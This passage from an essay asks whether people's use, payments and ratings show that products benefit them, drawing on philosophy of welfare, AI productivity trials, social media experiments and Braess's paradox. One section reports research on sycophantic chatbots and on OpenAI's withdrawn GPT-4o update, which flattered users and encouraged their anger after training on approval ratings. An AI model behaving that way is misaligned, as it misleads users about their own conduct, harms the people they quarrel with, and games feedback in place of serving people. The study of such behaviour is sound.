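Finally, passing the test doesn't make this the best loan for Dana. It may be better than eviction but much worse than an equally practical alternative. If the lender had stopped charging after two renewals, for example, she would have kept her home for $135.

### Informed-preference theories

Von Wright's test belongs to a family of theories that define a person's good by what she would want with better information. Henry Sidgwick, an English utilitarian, considered such a definition in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. It defines a man's good on the whole as what he would now want if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to him. This requires more than von Wright's test, because someone can know that smoking causes cancer without being able to imagine having it.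 Sidgwick went on to argue that the ultimate good is pleasure.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", meaning repeated and vivid reflection on the relevant facts. A man who dislikes all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose that dislike after thinking often enough about how most dogs behave. Brandt counted only information available at the time. A smoker's desire for cigarettes could therefore have passed his test before anyone had evidence that they cause cancer, although on von Wright's test the cigarettes were already harming the smoker.

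Peter Railton, another American philosopher, proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what a fully informed version of him would want his actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and longs for milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk is hard to digest, so a fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids instead. Railton's test asks what the informed self would want for the uninformed one because the two can have different needs. Someone who knew everything would have no use for a street map, but she would want her lost and ignorant self to have one. Von Wright's test needs the same refinement, so Dana has her knowledge only while she chooses, and the lives she compares are those of a borrower who lacks it.

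All these theories have trouble with unselfish preferences. A soldier who dies to save his officer may know exactly what he is doing and prefer it to surviving. By von Wright's test, dying was then beneficial to him, which is hard to believe. Von Wright could restrict the test to what a person wants for himself, but to separate those wants from unselfish ones, he would probably have to rely on the idea of welfare that the test is supposed to explain.

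### Knowing too much

David Sobel and Connie Rosati, in articles published in 1994 and 1995, doubted that anybody could take in all the information. To compare two ways of life, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside. Sobel's example is the life of an Amish person who knows little of the world outside. Someone who already knew many other ways of life couldn't experience it as that person does. A defender might imagine the person making the comparison living each life in turn, forgetting it before the next, and recovering all the memories at the end. But she might then be too bewildered to compare them.

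Rosati added that a person's character limits what he can appreciate. A very shy man can't learn what a party is like for someone outgoing without becoming less shy. If learning everything changed him completely, the person choosing would no longer be much like him. It isn't clear why that person's preferences should settle what is good for the shy man.

For small decisions, von Wright has a good reply. He requires only that no further correction of the person's causal beliefs would change her preference, not that she know everything. Dana would have to know about her landlord, her wages and the fees, and learning these facts would not turn her into somebody else. The reply is weaker for decisions that shape a life. Von Wright says it is easier to judge whether exercise will do a man good than whether he should go into business or study medicine, and that some questions are so difficult that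 it is useless to try to answer them.

Another problem is that X itself may change what a person values. Suppose a woman would choose to remain childless even if she knew all the consequences, but would love a child too much to wish it away if she had one. The test gives one answer before the birth and another after it. Von Wright accepts that values change and that people come to regret their choices, but his definition doesn't specify which preference should count. The same problem affects evidence from users, who may approve of a product that has changed their values even if they would have rejected it beforehand with full knowledge.

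### Wants that adapt to deprivation

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people unconsciously adjust to what they can get. The economist Amartya Sen thought this adjustment made satisfaction a poor measure of how badly off people are, because someone who has been poor all her life may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting what she has no hope of getting.

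Sen's evidence included a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the worst of the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5 percent described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of widows, although Sen thought widows were particularly likely to be in poor health. The widows may have been ill, but in Bradshaw's terms they had little felt need for a doctor.

More information would correct some adaptive preferences. A widow who learned that treatment could end her constant tiredness might well want it. But deprivation could also make her value her own comfort less, and learning about medicine might not change that. If she would still turn down treatment because she thought it wasted on a widow, then by von Wright's test it wouldn't benefit her. That conclusion seems merely to repeat the injustice that taught her to think so.

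Still, adaptation is not always a defect. A runner who loses a leg and takes up chess has adapted to a loss, but few people would deny that his love of chess is a real guide to his good. Elster distinguished unconscious adjustment from the deliberate shaping of one's own desires. This distinction accounts for the runner's case if he cultivated his interest in chess on purpose, but less well if the interest grew on him. A critic who distrusted every adapted preference could, like Marcuse, dismiss whatever people said.

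### Whether there is a preference to find

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), questioned whether people have settled preferences beneath their mistakes. They criticised behavioural economists who hold that a person's real preferences are those the person would have without errors of attention, reasoning and self-control. This view treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology.

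One of their examples is a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. A customer might choose cake when cake comes first and fruit when fruit does. He could know all about calories and reason perfectly, but still find the cake more tempting when it is at the front. Nobody could then find his true preference by removing his errors, because he may not have a preference that is independent of the display. Each time he definitely wants what he picks, so he isn't simply indifferent.

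For such a customer, the third step of von Wright's test has no single answer. But this doesn't affect every choice. Dana would prefer $270 in fees to a $1,200 eviction however anyone put the question. How much she would pay to avoid asking her sister is less certain, and could depend on whether the clerk at the loan shop mentioned her family. The objection is strongest for trivial or finely balanced choices, which include many purchases.

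### What people are able to do and be

Sen and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed a rival account, the capability approach, which judges how well people are doing by what they can do and be. A person's "functionings" are things such as reading, being healthy and seeing friends. Her capabilities are the functionings open to her, whether or not she chooses them. This approach helps with adaptive preferences, because a widow who can't get medical care lacks a capability even if she never complains.

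London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use it to define when an AI system benefits the person it assists. They write a person's functionings as

b = f(x; s, c)

where x is her resources, s is the condition of her society, c is her own characteristics, and f is how she uses what she has. For example, an older woman can read books of her choice only if she can see and read, has the means of getting to a library, and lives somewhere that has libraries and lets her use them. Another library card will not help her if her eyesight is failing.

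London and Heidari define a person's freedom as all the combinations of functionings open to her. Her "real freedom" includes only the combinations that also meet a minimum standard for basic capabilities, such as health, friendship and control over her surroundings. They also distinguish her considered values, which reflect her informed idea of a good life, from passing preferences such as a sudden craving. They count one option as better than another only if it serves each of her goals at least as well and at least one of them better, rather than reducing her values to a single number.

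London and Heidari say a system gives a person a "weak benefit" if it improves her options, judged only by her passing preferences. For example, a smart speaker lets someone play music without reaching for a phone. The benefit is "meaningful" if the system improves her real freedom or helps her carry out the plans she values most. A meal planner could do this for an older adult in early cognitive decline by suggesting healthy menus within her budget, keeping track of the shopping and helping her through the recipes. Almost any system gives somebody a weak benefit, and London and Heidari warn that people may take this as a promise of something more important. Their weak benefit is close to von Wright's idea of the merely useful.

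London and Heidari's formula for weak benefit is too weak even for this purpose. It requires that every old option have a new one at least as good, and that some new option be better than some old one. If she could already have either tea or coffee and preferred tea, an interaction that changed nothing would meet both conditions. Their explanation in words shows they meant that the system must add options or replace some with better ones. Their formula for advancing someone's plans avoids the mistake because it requires something better than one of the best options she had before.

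The capability approach still requires value judgments. Someone has to set the minimum standards, and above those standards London and Heidari rely on the person's considered values, which raise the same difficulties as informed preferences. They also assess the options a person has before she chooses, not the results of a bad choice. On their account, a new loan shop could therefore improve Dana's options even though the loan she took there harmed her on von Wright's test. To judge whether people benefit from a product, one would usually want to know both what it enables them to do and what happens to them when they use it.

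### Who may act on the judgment

Von Wright held that a judgment about what is good for somebody else can be objectively true, since it depends on facts about consequences and about that person's values. But judging another person's good correctly does not by itself give anyone the right to impose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the philosopher James Griffin's example of scholars who must choose between a library extension and exercise equipment. An outsider might say that they need the equipment and merely want the books. Griffin thought it would be odd to give them the equipment if they valued it less. Defenders of need-based policy reply that the people concerned can help decide what they need. The scholars could then argue for their library.

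Paternalism means interfering with someone for his own good. London and Heidari allow it in rare cases, and adapt an example in which two friends are talking on a subway platform. One wants to go uptown, but is so absorbed in the conversation that he boards a downtown train, and the other pulls him off. They say this is justified because the other man knows what his friend would choose if he were paying attention, the friend doesn't know a fact that would change his mind, there is no time to tell him, and the interference is less bad for him than the mistake would be. Injuring him to keep him off the train would not be justified. Mill's bystander at the unsafe bridge would meet the same conditions.

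London and Heidari describe a harder case in which someone buys a system to monitor an older relative. The buyer cares most about the relative's safety, but the relative may care more about privacy. If so, the system serves the buyer's idea of a good old age and fails the condition that whoever interferes should know what the other person would choose. London and Heidari think such misjudgments are likely to be common, which is a good reason to ask the relative first.

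A ban on payday loans would be hard to justify under London and Heidari's conditions, which apply only to people who are ignorant of some fact. Where borrowers don't know the likely cost, a lender could tell them what people usually end up paying. And for most of the borrowers Allcott and his colleagues studied, the main problem was temptation rather than ignorance. Von Wright says there is nothing absurd in sincerely regretting a choice and then making it again when the temptation is near.

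London and Heidari's own examples suggest another justification. A man who expects to get drunk may install software that stops him from sending messages until he is sober. He may know every relevant fact when he tries to send one. They think the restriction is acceptable mainly because he asked for it himself, for a limited time and purpose. Dana could similarly ask lenders to refuse her a third renewal. A law imposing this limit on everyone would also protect borrowers who never thought to ask, but it would stop someone expecting a tax refund next week from renewing once more.

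## What use, payment and user ratings show about benefit

Whether Dana's loan benefited her depends on what would have happened without it. Companies rarely know how their customers would have fared without a product. They do know how often people use it, what they pay for it and how they rate it, but these figures alone don't show whether it benefited them.

A man might wear a sleep-tracking ring every night, be willing to pay $200 to replace it, and give it five stars, yet sleep no better than he would without it. Finding out would require measuring his sleep and comparing it with that of similar people who had no ring. Use, payment and ratings therefore all differ from a thing's measurable effect on someone. Even a measured effect, such as an extra half-hour of sleep, is a benefit only if it makes his life go better.

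Such comparisons can test step 2 of the argument from usefulness to benefit, which goes from use to people's ends, and step 3, which goes from those ends to people's welfare.

### Perceived usefulness

In 1989, the information systems researcher Fred Davis published the technology acceptance model, which predicts that office workers will use new software if they believe it will help them and is easy to use. He called the first belief "perceived usefulness" and defined it as the degree to which a person believes that a system would improve their job performance. He measured it with a questionnaire that asked people whether they agreed with six statements, such as that the system would let them finish tasks more quickly.

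Perceived usefulness predicted use fairly well. In one of Davis's studies, its correlation with how much people said they used a program was 0.63, compared with 0.45 for perceived ease of use. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.) But people who wrongly believe that a program speeds them up will use it as much as people who are right, so the correlation doesn't show whether the belief is true. Davis himself warned that people may overrate a system and adopt one that makes their work worse.

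When a company reports that 90 percent of its users find its software useful, it is usually reporting perceived usefulness. The figure may help the company forecast sales, but finding out whether the software makes anybody faster requires timing people as they work.

### Developers who misjudged their speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared how much time programmers thought AI tools saved them with how long their tasks took. Researchers at METR, an organisation that studies what AI systems can do, had 16 programmers work on 246 tasks in software projects on which they had worked for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The programmers predicted that the tools would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they estimated a saving of 20 percent.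 Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed.

This is a clear failure of step 2, at least if the programmers' aim was to save time. It is surprising because they had the advantages Mill thought users have, since they knew their own work well and judged it from recent experience. But a programmer who does a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. Outside experts overestimated the benefit too, so a manager who followed the experts instead of the programmers would have made the same mistake.

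A programmer could reasonably prefer 119 easy minutes to 100 hard ones, which may justify using the tools but doesn't make the estimates of time correct. A better reason for caution is that 16 people working on code they knew unusually well may not be typical.

The result also describes the tools of early 2025, and newer evidence suggests that AI tools save time instead. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18 percent less time among the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial and 4 percent less among the 47 newcomers. The margins of error run from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the first group, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the second, so the tools may have made no difference in either group.

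METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the people and tasks that would have shown the biggest gains were often missing. Participants had to do half their tasks without AI, and more developers refused to take part than before. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Some developers worked on something else while their AI agents were running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR calls its data very weak evidence of how much the tools' effect has grown.

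A defender of user choice can fairly count the refusals as evidence. Turning down $50 an hour costs more than ticking a box in a questionnaire, so these developers must value the tools highly. But the programmers in the first trial were probably sincere too. A refusal shows how firmly someone believes a tool helps, but the belief could still be false. Refusals also make the belief harder to test, because the people who value a tool most are the least willing to go without it for a comparison.

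Even an accurate measure of speed would not show how much more the developers achieved. Some told METR that once they had AI agents, they switched to kinds of task that suited the tools. A developer who finishes twice as many tasks may have picked less important ones. In a survey in May, METR (2026) therefore asked people separately how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced with it. METR considers such surveys a useful addition to other evidence, but flawed because people find it difficult to answer complicated questions about quantities.

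### More code but few more downloads

Programmers write code so that somebody can use the finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that edit code alongside the programmer; and agents that complete whole tasks alone. Together, the tools raised the number of commits, or saved batches of changes, by 180 percent. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50 percent, and the number of releases, or finished versions for people to use, by 30 percent.

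The gap was even wider for agents that work alongside the programmer. Developers who adopted them changed 741 percent more lines of code but released only 20 percent more software. Demirer and colleagues explain this by the work that people still had to do, such as reviewing and testing the code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. That is close to zero, at which the two would be needed in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and making ten times as many left shoes would not increase the number of pairs sold.

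The economists also looked at whether anyone used the extra software. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 came out in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps did not receive more ratings in total in their first three months, a rough measure of use. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79 to 86 percent. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome browser extensions did not increase either.

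This study was not a randomised trial, and developers may take up a new tool when they are about to be busy anyway. To check for this, the economists looked at developers who had bought a GitHub subscription without AI features. Their activity jumped but soon fell back, whereas the increase after developers adopted AI agents lasted for the 30 weeks of the study.

The developers may well have achieved their immediate goals, because they wrote more code and released more software. But for whoever pays them, the code is only a means, and the study gives little evidence that the public benefited much from it. Their case is similar to that of the firm that produces reports faster so that managers can hold more reviews.

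But downloads are an imperfect measure of benefit. An app that a father writes to keep track of his daughter's medicines may matter a great deal to the four people who use it. The paper goes too far when it says that its evidence rules out gains from apps that suit particular people better. Elsewhere it is more careful, accepting that ratings and downloads may not reflect an app's value and that people take time to discover new apps. It also leaves out the software that companies write for their own use. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, a report from MIT's business school, writes that Demirer blames the gap on ways of working that companies designed before AI. If he is right, the gap may narrow as companies change them.

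### When users are right

Other trials found that the things people chose to use helped them. Reddy and colleagues (2018) gave free reading glasses to tea pickers in Assam who were over 40 and whose near vision had weakened, while a comparison group had to wait for theirs. The glasses raised the amount of tea a worker picked each day by about a fifth. By the end of the trial, roughly 85 percent of the pickers given glasses were wearing them.

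AI tools can do well in such tests too. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave professionals short writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those who had it took about 40 percent less time, and graders scored their work 18 percent higher. Two weeks later, they were twice as likely as the others to say they were using it in their jobs. Demirer and colleagues cite a review in which most measured gains from AI on individual tasks were between 15 and 50 percent.

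In both cases, people were in a good position to judge. A tea picker can take her glasses off and see the difference, and somebody who often writes short reports knows roughly how long one takes. A programmer fixing an unfamiliar fault has no such standard, because the fix might take an hour or a day. Someone relying on user reports would therefore want to know how easily the users could have noticed a mistake in their own judgment.

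These trials mainly support step 2. The glasses trial comes closest to supporting step 3 as well, because people who can see what is in their hands are better off in most of what they do. Whether the writers benefited depends on what happened to the time they saved. An employee who goes home early may benefit, but one who is given twice as many reports to write may not.

### What Facebook users wanted for leaving

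People lose nothing by exaggerating in a survey, so many economists put more trust in what they will pay for a thing, or what they would accept for giving it up. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) compared such a valuation with a measure of well-being. In the autumn of 2018, the researchers recruited 2,844 American Facebook users and asked each of them for the smallest payment that would persuade them to deactivate their account for four weeks.

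The economists gave people a reason to answer honestly by fixing the offer without looking at their answers. Anyone who had asked for less than the offer received the full offer and had to leave Facebook, while anyone who had asked for more stayed and got nothing. Someone who would leave for $60 gains nothing by asking for $120, and may miss an offer of $102.

Adjusted to match the average American user, the median answer was $100 and the mean was $180. In an earlier version with the same title, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) note that for 172 million American users this could mean several hundred billion dollars a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a thing beyond what they pay for it.

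The economists then randomly chose some of the 58 percent of participants who had asked for less than $102, and paid them $102 to leave Facebook. More than 90 percent of those paid stayed off it. They gained about an hour a day, and spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarised views on political issues.

The economists measured their well-being with questions on topics such as happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, and found that it improved by 0.09 standard deviations. That would move somebody from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. The economists say it is 25 to 40 percent of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help and therapy. Most of those who had left agreed that leaving had been good for them.

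So people wanted about $100 to give up something that was making them slightly less happy. This appears to refute step 3 for Facebook. Perhaps they had failed to predict how life without it would be. Allcott and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people expected 20 minutes on Facebook to improve their mood, but it made them feel worse.

The economists measured this mistake by asking everyone, at the start and again after the first month, how much they would want to be paid to leave Facebook for a second month. By the time they were asked again, some people had spent a month off Facebook and the rest had not. Valuations could have changed in both groups for other reasons, such as the end of the election campaign, but only one group had learned what leaving was like. The difference between the two groups' changes therefore shows the effect of that experience. The experience lowered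 the valuation by 13 percent, and the economists thought even this might overstate the mistake.

If we take 13 percent off the mean of $180, people would still want about $157 to stay off Facebook. This gives the user's defender a good argument. Von Wright asked what a person would prefer if she knew the consequences, and these people still wanted a substantial payment when they knew them much better than before. In a summary by the American Economic Association, Allcott says that people missed Facebook while they were off it and valued it well above other popular services such as Netflix. They may have had good reasons that questions about happiness don't cover, such as following the news or keeping up with a cousin abroad. The economists also didn't observe how leaving affected the people who wanted $102 or more, who may have had the most to lose.

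In 2019 the economists wrote that people's mistakes about Facebook were probably minor compared with its value to them. In the abstract of the published article, they wrote instead that the usual measures may overstate that value. Both statements can be true, because a valuation that is 13 percent too high can still be mostly right.

A critic should therefore not rely on the 13 percent alone. One of the critic's better arguments is that the price people ask to leave Facebook depends on more than how much it benefits them. A student may leave for $40 because she needs the money, while a richer friend who gets less from it asks for $200, so adding up these prices across the country doesn't measure total welfare. Another is that some people may ask a high price mainly because everyone they know has stayed, and they would be happy if the whole group left.

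Larger experiments before the 2020 election also found small improvements. Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who did so for only one. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and by 0.041 for those who left Instagram. The Facebook effect would move the median person to about the 52nd percentile. Effects this small make it hard to argue that these services make the average user miserable, but they don't suggest that using them makes people happier either.

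### Flattering advice

People may also give high ratings to advice that serves them badly. Many now ask chatbots about quarrels with friends and relatives, and chatbots tend to take their side. Researchers call a model's excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

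The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these Reddit disputes and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum that they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to either support or criticise the user.

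People who talked to the flattering chatbot about their own quarrel felt 25 percent more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10 percent less willing to repair the quarrel, for instance by apologising. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported the ratings from the live conversations in an earlier version of the study with the same title. People rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9 percent higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

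The live experiment has a weakness that favours the user's defender. Its critical chatbot was told to treat whatever the user had done as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and nobody talked to a neutral adviser. Some of the difference may therefore have come from the critical chatbot making people feel guilty, perhaps without good reason, since the researchers had no independent judgment of who was to blame. The experiments with imagined disputes are better in this respect, because the critical reply agreed with what most readers of the forum thought, but their participants had no real friendship at stake. None of the experiments checked whether people eventually apologised.

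Comfort can also be good for people after a quarrel, and some people apologise too readily. If the participants had wanted comfort and knew they were getting it, their high ratings would be reasonable. But Cheng and colleagues report that people called the flattering chatbot objective and fair about as often as they did the critical one. They apparently thought they were getting an outside opinion. They were a little like the borrowers who relied on the lender for accurate information.

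The ratings also leave out the friend in the quarrel, who may be waiting for an apology and can't rate the conversation that made one less likely. The flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, too. These findings therefore count against both step 3 and step 4, which extends the user's gain to everyone affected.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A company that trains its product on user ratings can build this kind of mistake into the product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

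OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes reduced the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. It says user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

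OpenAI also relied on users when it decided whether to release the model. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked it. The company had no test for flattery at that stage. It released the model, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

High ratings are weaker evidence of benefit when a company has trained its product to get them. In the first section's invented example, users praised 90 percent of beneficial things and 60 percent of the rest. Suppose companies adjust their products until users praise 85 percent of the rest. The ratio between the two rates falls from 1.5 to about 1.06, so someone who gave a product a 50 percent chance of being beneficial should raise that only to about 51 percent on hearing that users praise it. Complaints may remain informative, since a company that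 trains for approval has no reason to produce them. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

This episode also partly supports those who defend user choice. OpenAI says that it watched early use and feedback over the weekend after the release, and that by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. So several days of feedback from many people may have helped to correct what a small trial had missed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret advice they liked at first, but not when someone has lost a friend and still believes, months later, that the chatbot was right about the quarrel.

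### How two developers define helpfulness

Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Both companies distinguish doing what a user asks from serving the user's longer-term interests, though in different ways.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, counts the user's long-term well-being as part of helpfulness. Claude is supposed to consider what a person is asking for, what they ultimately want to achieve, and whether the help is good for them. The constitution warns that technology can easily serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. It says Claude should not flatter people or try to keep them talking, and should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about them is. It allows people to rely on Claude if they would endorse this on reflection.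 For example, a person who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, and Claude can simply write it for them. The requirement that people would endorse their reliance on reflection is close to informed-preference theories of welfare and shares their difficulties.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives more attention to instructions and who may give them. It says that models should help users and developers achieve their goals. If a conversation seems to be going against a user's broader, long-term goals, the model should say so briefly and then respect the user's decision. The document names benefit to humanity as one of OpenAI's aims, but tells the model not to pursue it beyond its instructions. It has separate rules against flattery and against encouraging people to depend on the model emotionally or withdraw from others.

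The two documents would often lead to the same answer. If Dana asked for help writing a letter to renew her loan a third time, a model following either document should probably mention what the renewals had cost her and then write the letter. The documents differ more in the reasons they give the model. The Model Spec mainly has it compare a request with the user's own goals, while the constitution also has it care about how the user's life is going. This difference could matter if Dana was getting steadily deeper into debt but had no goal that conflicted with borrowing.

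Mill would probably have preferred the Model Spec's rule, because it resembles his advice to warn people and let them choose. He might have worried that a model that had known Dana for ten minutes would misjudge what was good for her. The constitution tries to address this by telling Claude to help people on their own terms and to respect choices it would not make itself. Claude still has to make a difficult judgment when someone's own terms seem to be harming them.

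Neither document is evidence that the models do what it describes. OpenAI points out that the Model Spec already discouraged flattery when it released the GPT-4o update. The company has since added tests for flattery to its pre-release checks, and it promised to hold back a model with behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

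## Things useful to each person and harmful to people together

Step 4 of the argument moves from each user's welfare to the welfare of everyone affected. This step can fail even when a thing affects only its users. People usually judge whether something helps them by taking what everyone else does as given. But everyone else judges the same way, and the result can be worse for all of them.

### A shortcut that slows everyone down

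The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described such a case in 1968. In a common version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning through either town A or town B. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. The narrow road comes first on the route through A and last on the route through B.

The drivers split evenly, since anyone on the busier route could save time by switching. With 2,000 cars on each route, each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

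The council then opens a link from A to B so short that crossing it takes no time. A driver can now take one narrow road to A, cross to B, and take the other narrow road to End. The first driver to try this takes about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes and saves 25. Other drivers follow and the narrow roads fill up. But a narrow road takes only 40 minutes even with all 4,000 cars on it, while a wide road takes 45, so every driver saves time by taking the narrow roads, whatever the others do. They all end up using the link, and each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes.

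The link is still useful to every driver. Given what the others do, it saves each of them five minutes, because an old route would now take 85 minutes. But each trip takes 15 minutes longer than it would if the link didn't exist. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting in a certain way whatever the others do, but they would all do better if nobody acted that way.

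None of the drivers has made a mistake, so better information would not help them. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) notes that even perfectly rational drivers with perfect traffic information could be expected to end up in this position. Mill's point that people know their own circumstances best doesn't solve the problem either, since these drivers already know everything that bears on their own choice.

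The harm depends on the number of drivers. With 1,000 drivers, the link would cut the journey from 50 minutes to 20. In this example, the link shortens the journey when there are fewer than 3,000 drivers and lengthens it when there are between 3,000 and 9,000. So drivers who praised the link when it opened may have been right at the time.

According to *Braess' Paradox in a Generalised Traffic Network* (2012), almost all networks contain links whose removal would shorten journeys at certain levels of traffic. This result is mathematical, and the evidence from real streets is less clear. When New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, congestion nearby fell, but some drivers may have stayed away that day.

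A shortcut can also be of no benefit to the people who use it. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, describes through drivers who can take a direct road in 60 minutes or a shortcut that takes 45 when it is clear. The shortcut joins a road that local drivers need. Through drivers choose the shortcut until a 15-minute queue forms on that road, and then the shortcut takes 60 minutes too. Closing it would save every local driver 15 minutes without making the through drivers' trips any longer, even though a traffic count would have shown that the shortcut was popular.

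### What students would pay for everyone to leave

Economists have paid individuals to leave Facebook, but nearly everyone those people knew stayed on it, so these experiments can't show whether users would be better off if they all left together. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this question with more than 1,000 American college students. The paper uses "product market trap" for a product that many people feel pressured to use because others do, but would prefer didn't exist.

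The researchers asked students who used TikTok and Instagram how much they would need to be paid to leave the platform for four weeks, first if the other students stayed and then if the researchers were asking the other students to leave too. Finally, they asked how much the students would pay, or need to be paid, for every participant at their university to leave the platform, including themselves.

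| Average answer from users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if other students are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| What they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

The average student wanted $55 to give up TikTok but would have paid $24 to lose it if everyone else lost it too. In a separate question, 57 percent of all participants said they would prefer a world without TikTok, and 58 percent said the same of Instagram. Only 5 percent would have preferred a world without map apps. Users who preferred a world without the platform most often said they stayed for fear of missing out, which was the main reason for 76 percent of those on Instagram and 40 percent of those on TikTok.

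Real money was at stake in these answers. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), each student chose between everyone leaving and everyone staying, with a cash payment sometimes attached to one of the options. The researchers said they would let one randomly chosen student decide for the rest if they could recruit two-thirds of the university. A student who turned down $20 that came with everyone staying was in effect paying $20 for everyone to leave.

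The evidence for a trap is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. About 60 percent of TikTok users put a negative value on having the platform on campus, compared with 46 percent of Instagram users. In the 2023 version of the study, the median Instagram user would have needed $10 to accept everyone leaving. But even among TikTok users, only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without the platform. Some of the others who valued it negatively may have wanted only a month's break.

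In the 2023 paper, only 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to join the deactivation study. Of those who refused, 39 percent preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of the users in the 2026 figures. The sample may therefore have overrepresented people who were tired of Instagram.

A student might also pay for everyone to leave because she thinks her classmates waste their evenings on TikTok, or because the researchers had promised to pay those classmates for leaving. Her payment would then reflect concern for them as well as her own welfare. When the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, users put a high positive value on having them, so the promised payments probably don't explain the result. But few people disapprove of maps, so disapproval of TikTok remains a possible explanation.

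The $39 figure suggests that a voluntary agreement to leave would be fragile. If students stayed only because their friends did, they should have asked for little money to leave once their friends were leaving. Most still wanted to be paid, so they would be tempted to go back. However, the students estimated that only 57 percent of their mutual friends on Instagram were at college with them, so some of the value they still saw in staying may have come from their other friends.

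### Why consumer surplus misreads a trap

Economists usually measure what a free product is worth to a user by asking how much she would want for giving it up while everyone else keeps it. Suppose a share X of other people use the product. Write u(1, X) for how well off she is if she uses it too, and u(0, X) for how well off she is if she doesn't. The usual measure of consumer surplus is then

u(1, X) − u(0, X).

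To find out whether the product's existence benefits her, one has to compare her position with a world in which nobody has it:

u(1, X) − u(0, 0).

The two measures agree if other people's use makes no difference to someone without the product, because u(0, X) then equals u(0, 0). This assumption is reasonable for toothpaste but false for Braess's link, since a driver who avoids the link takes 85 minutes when everyone else uses it and 65 when it doesn't exist. The link wastes 1,000 hours every morning, but an economist who added up what it saves each driver would credit it with saving 4,000 × 5 minutes, or about 333 hours.

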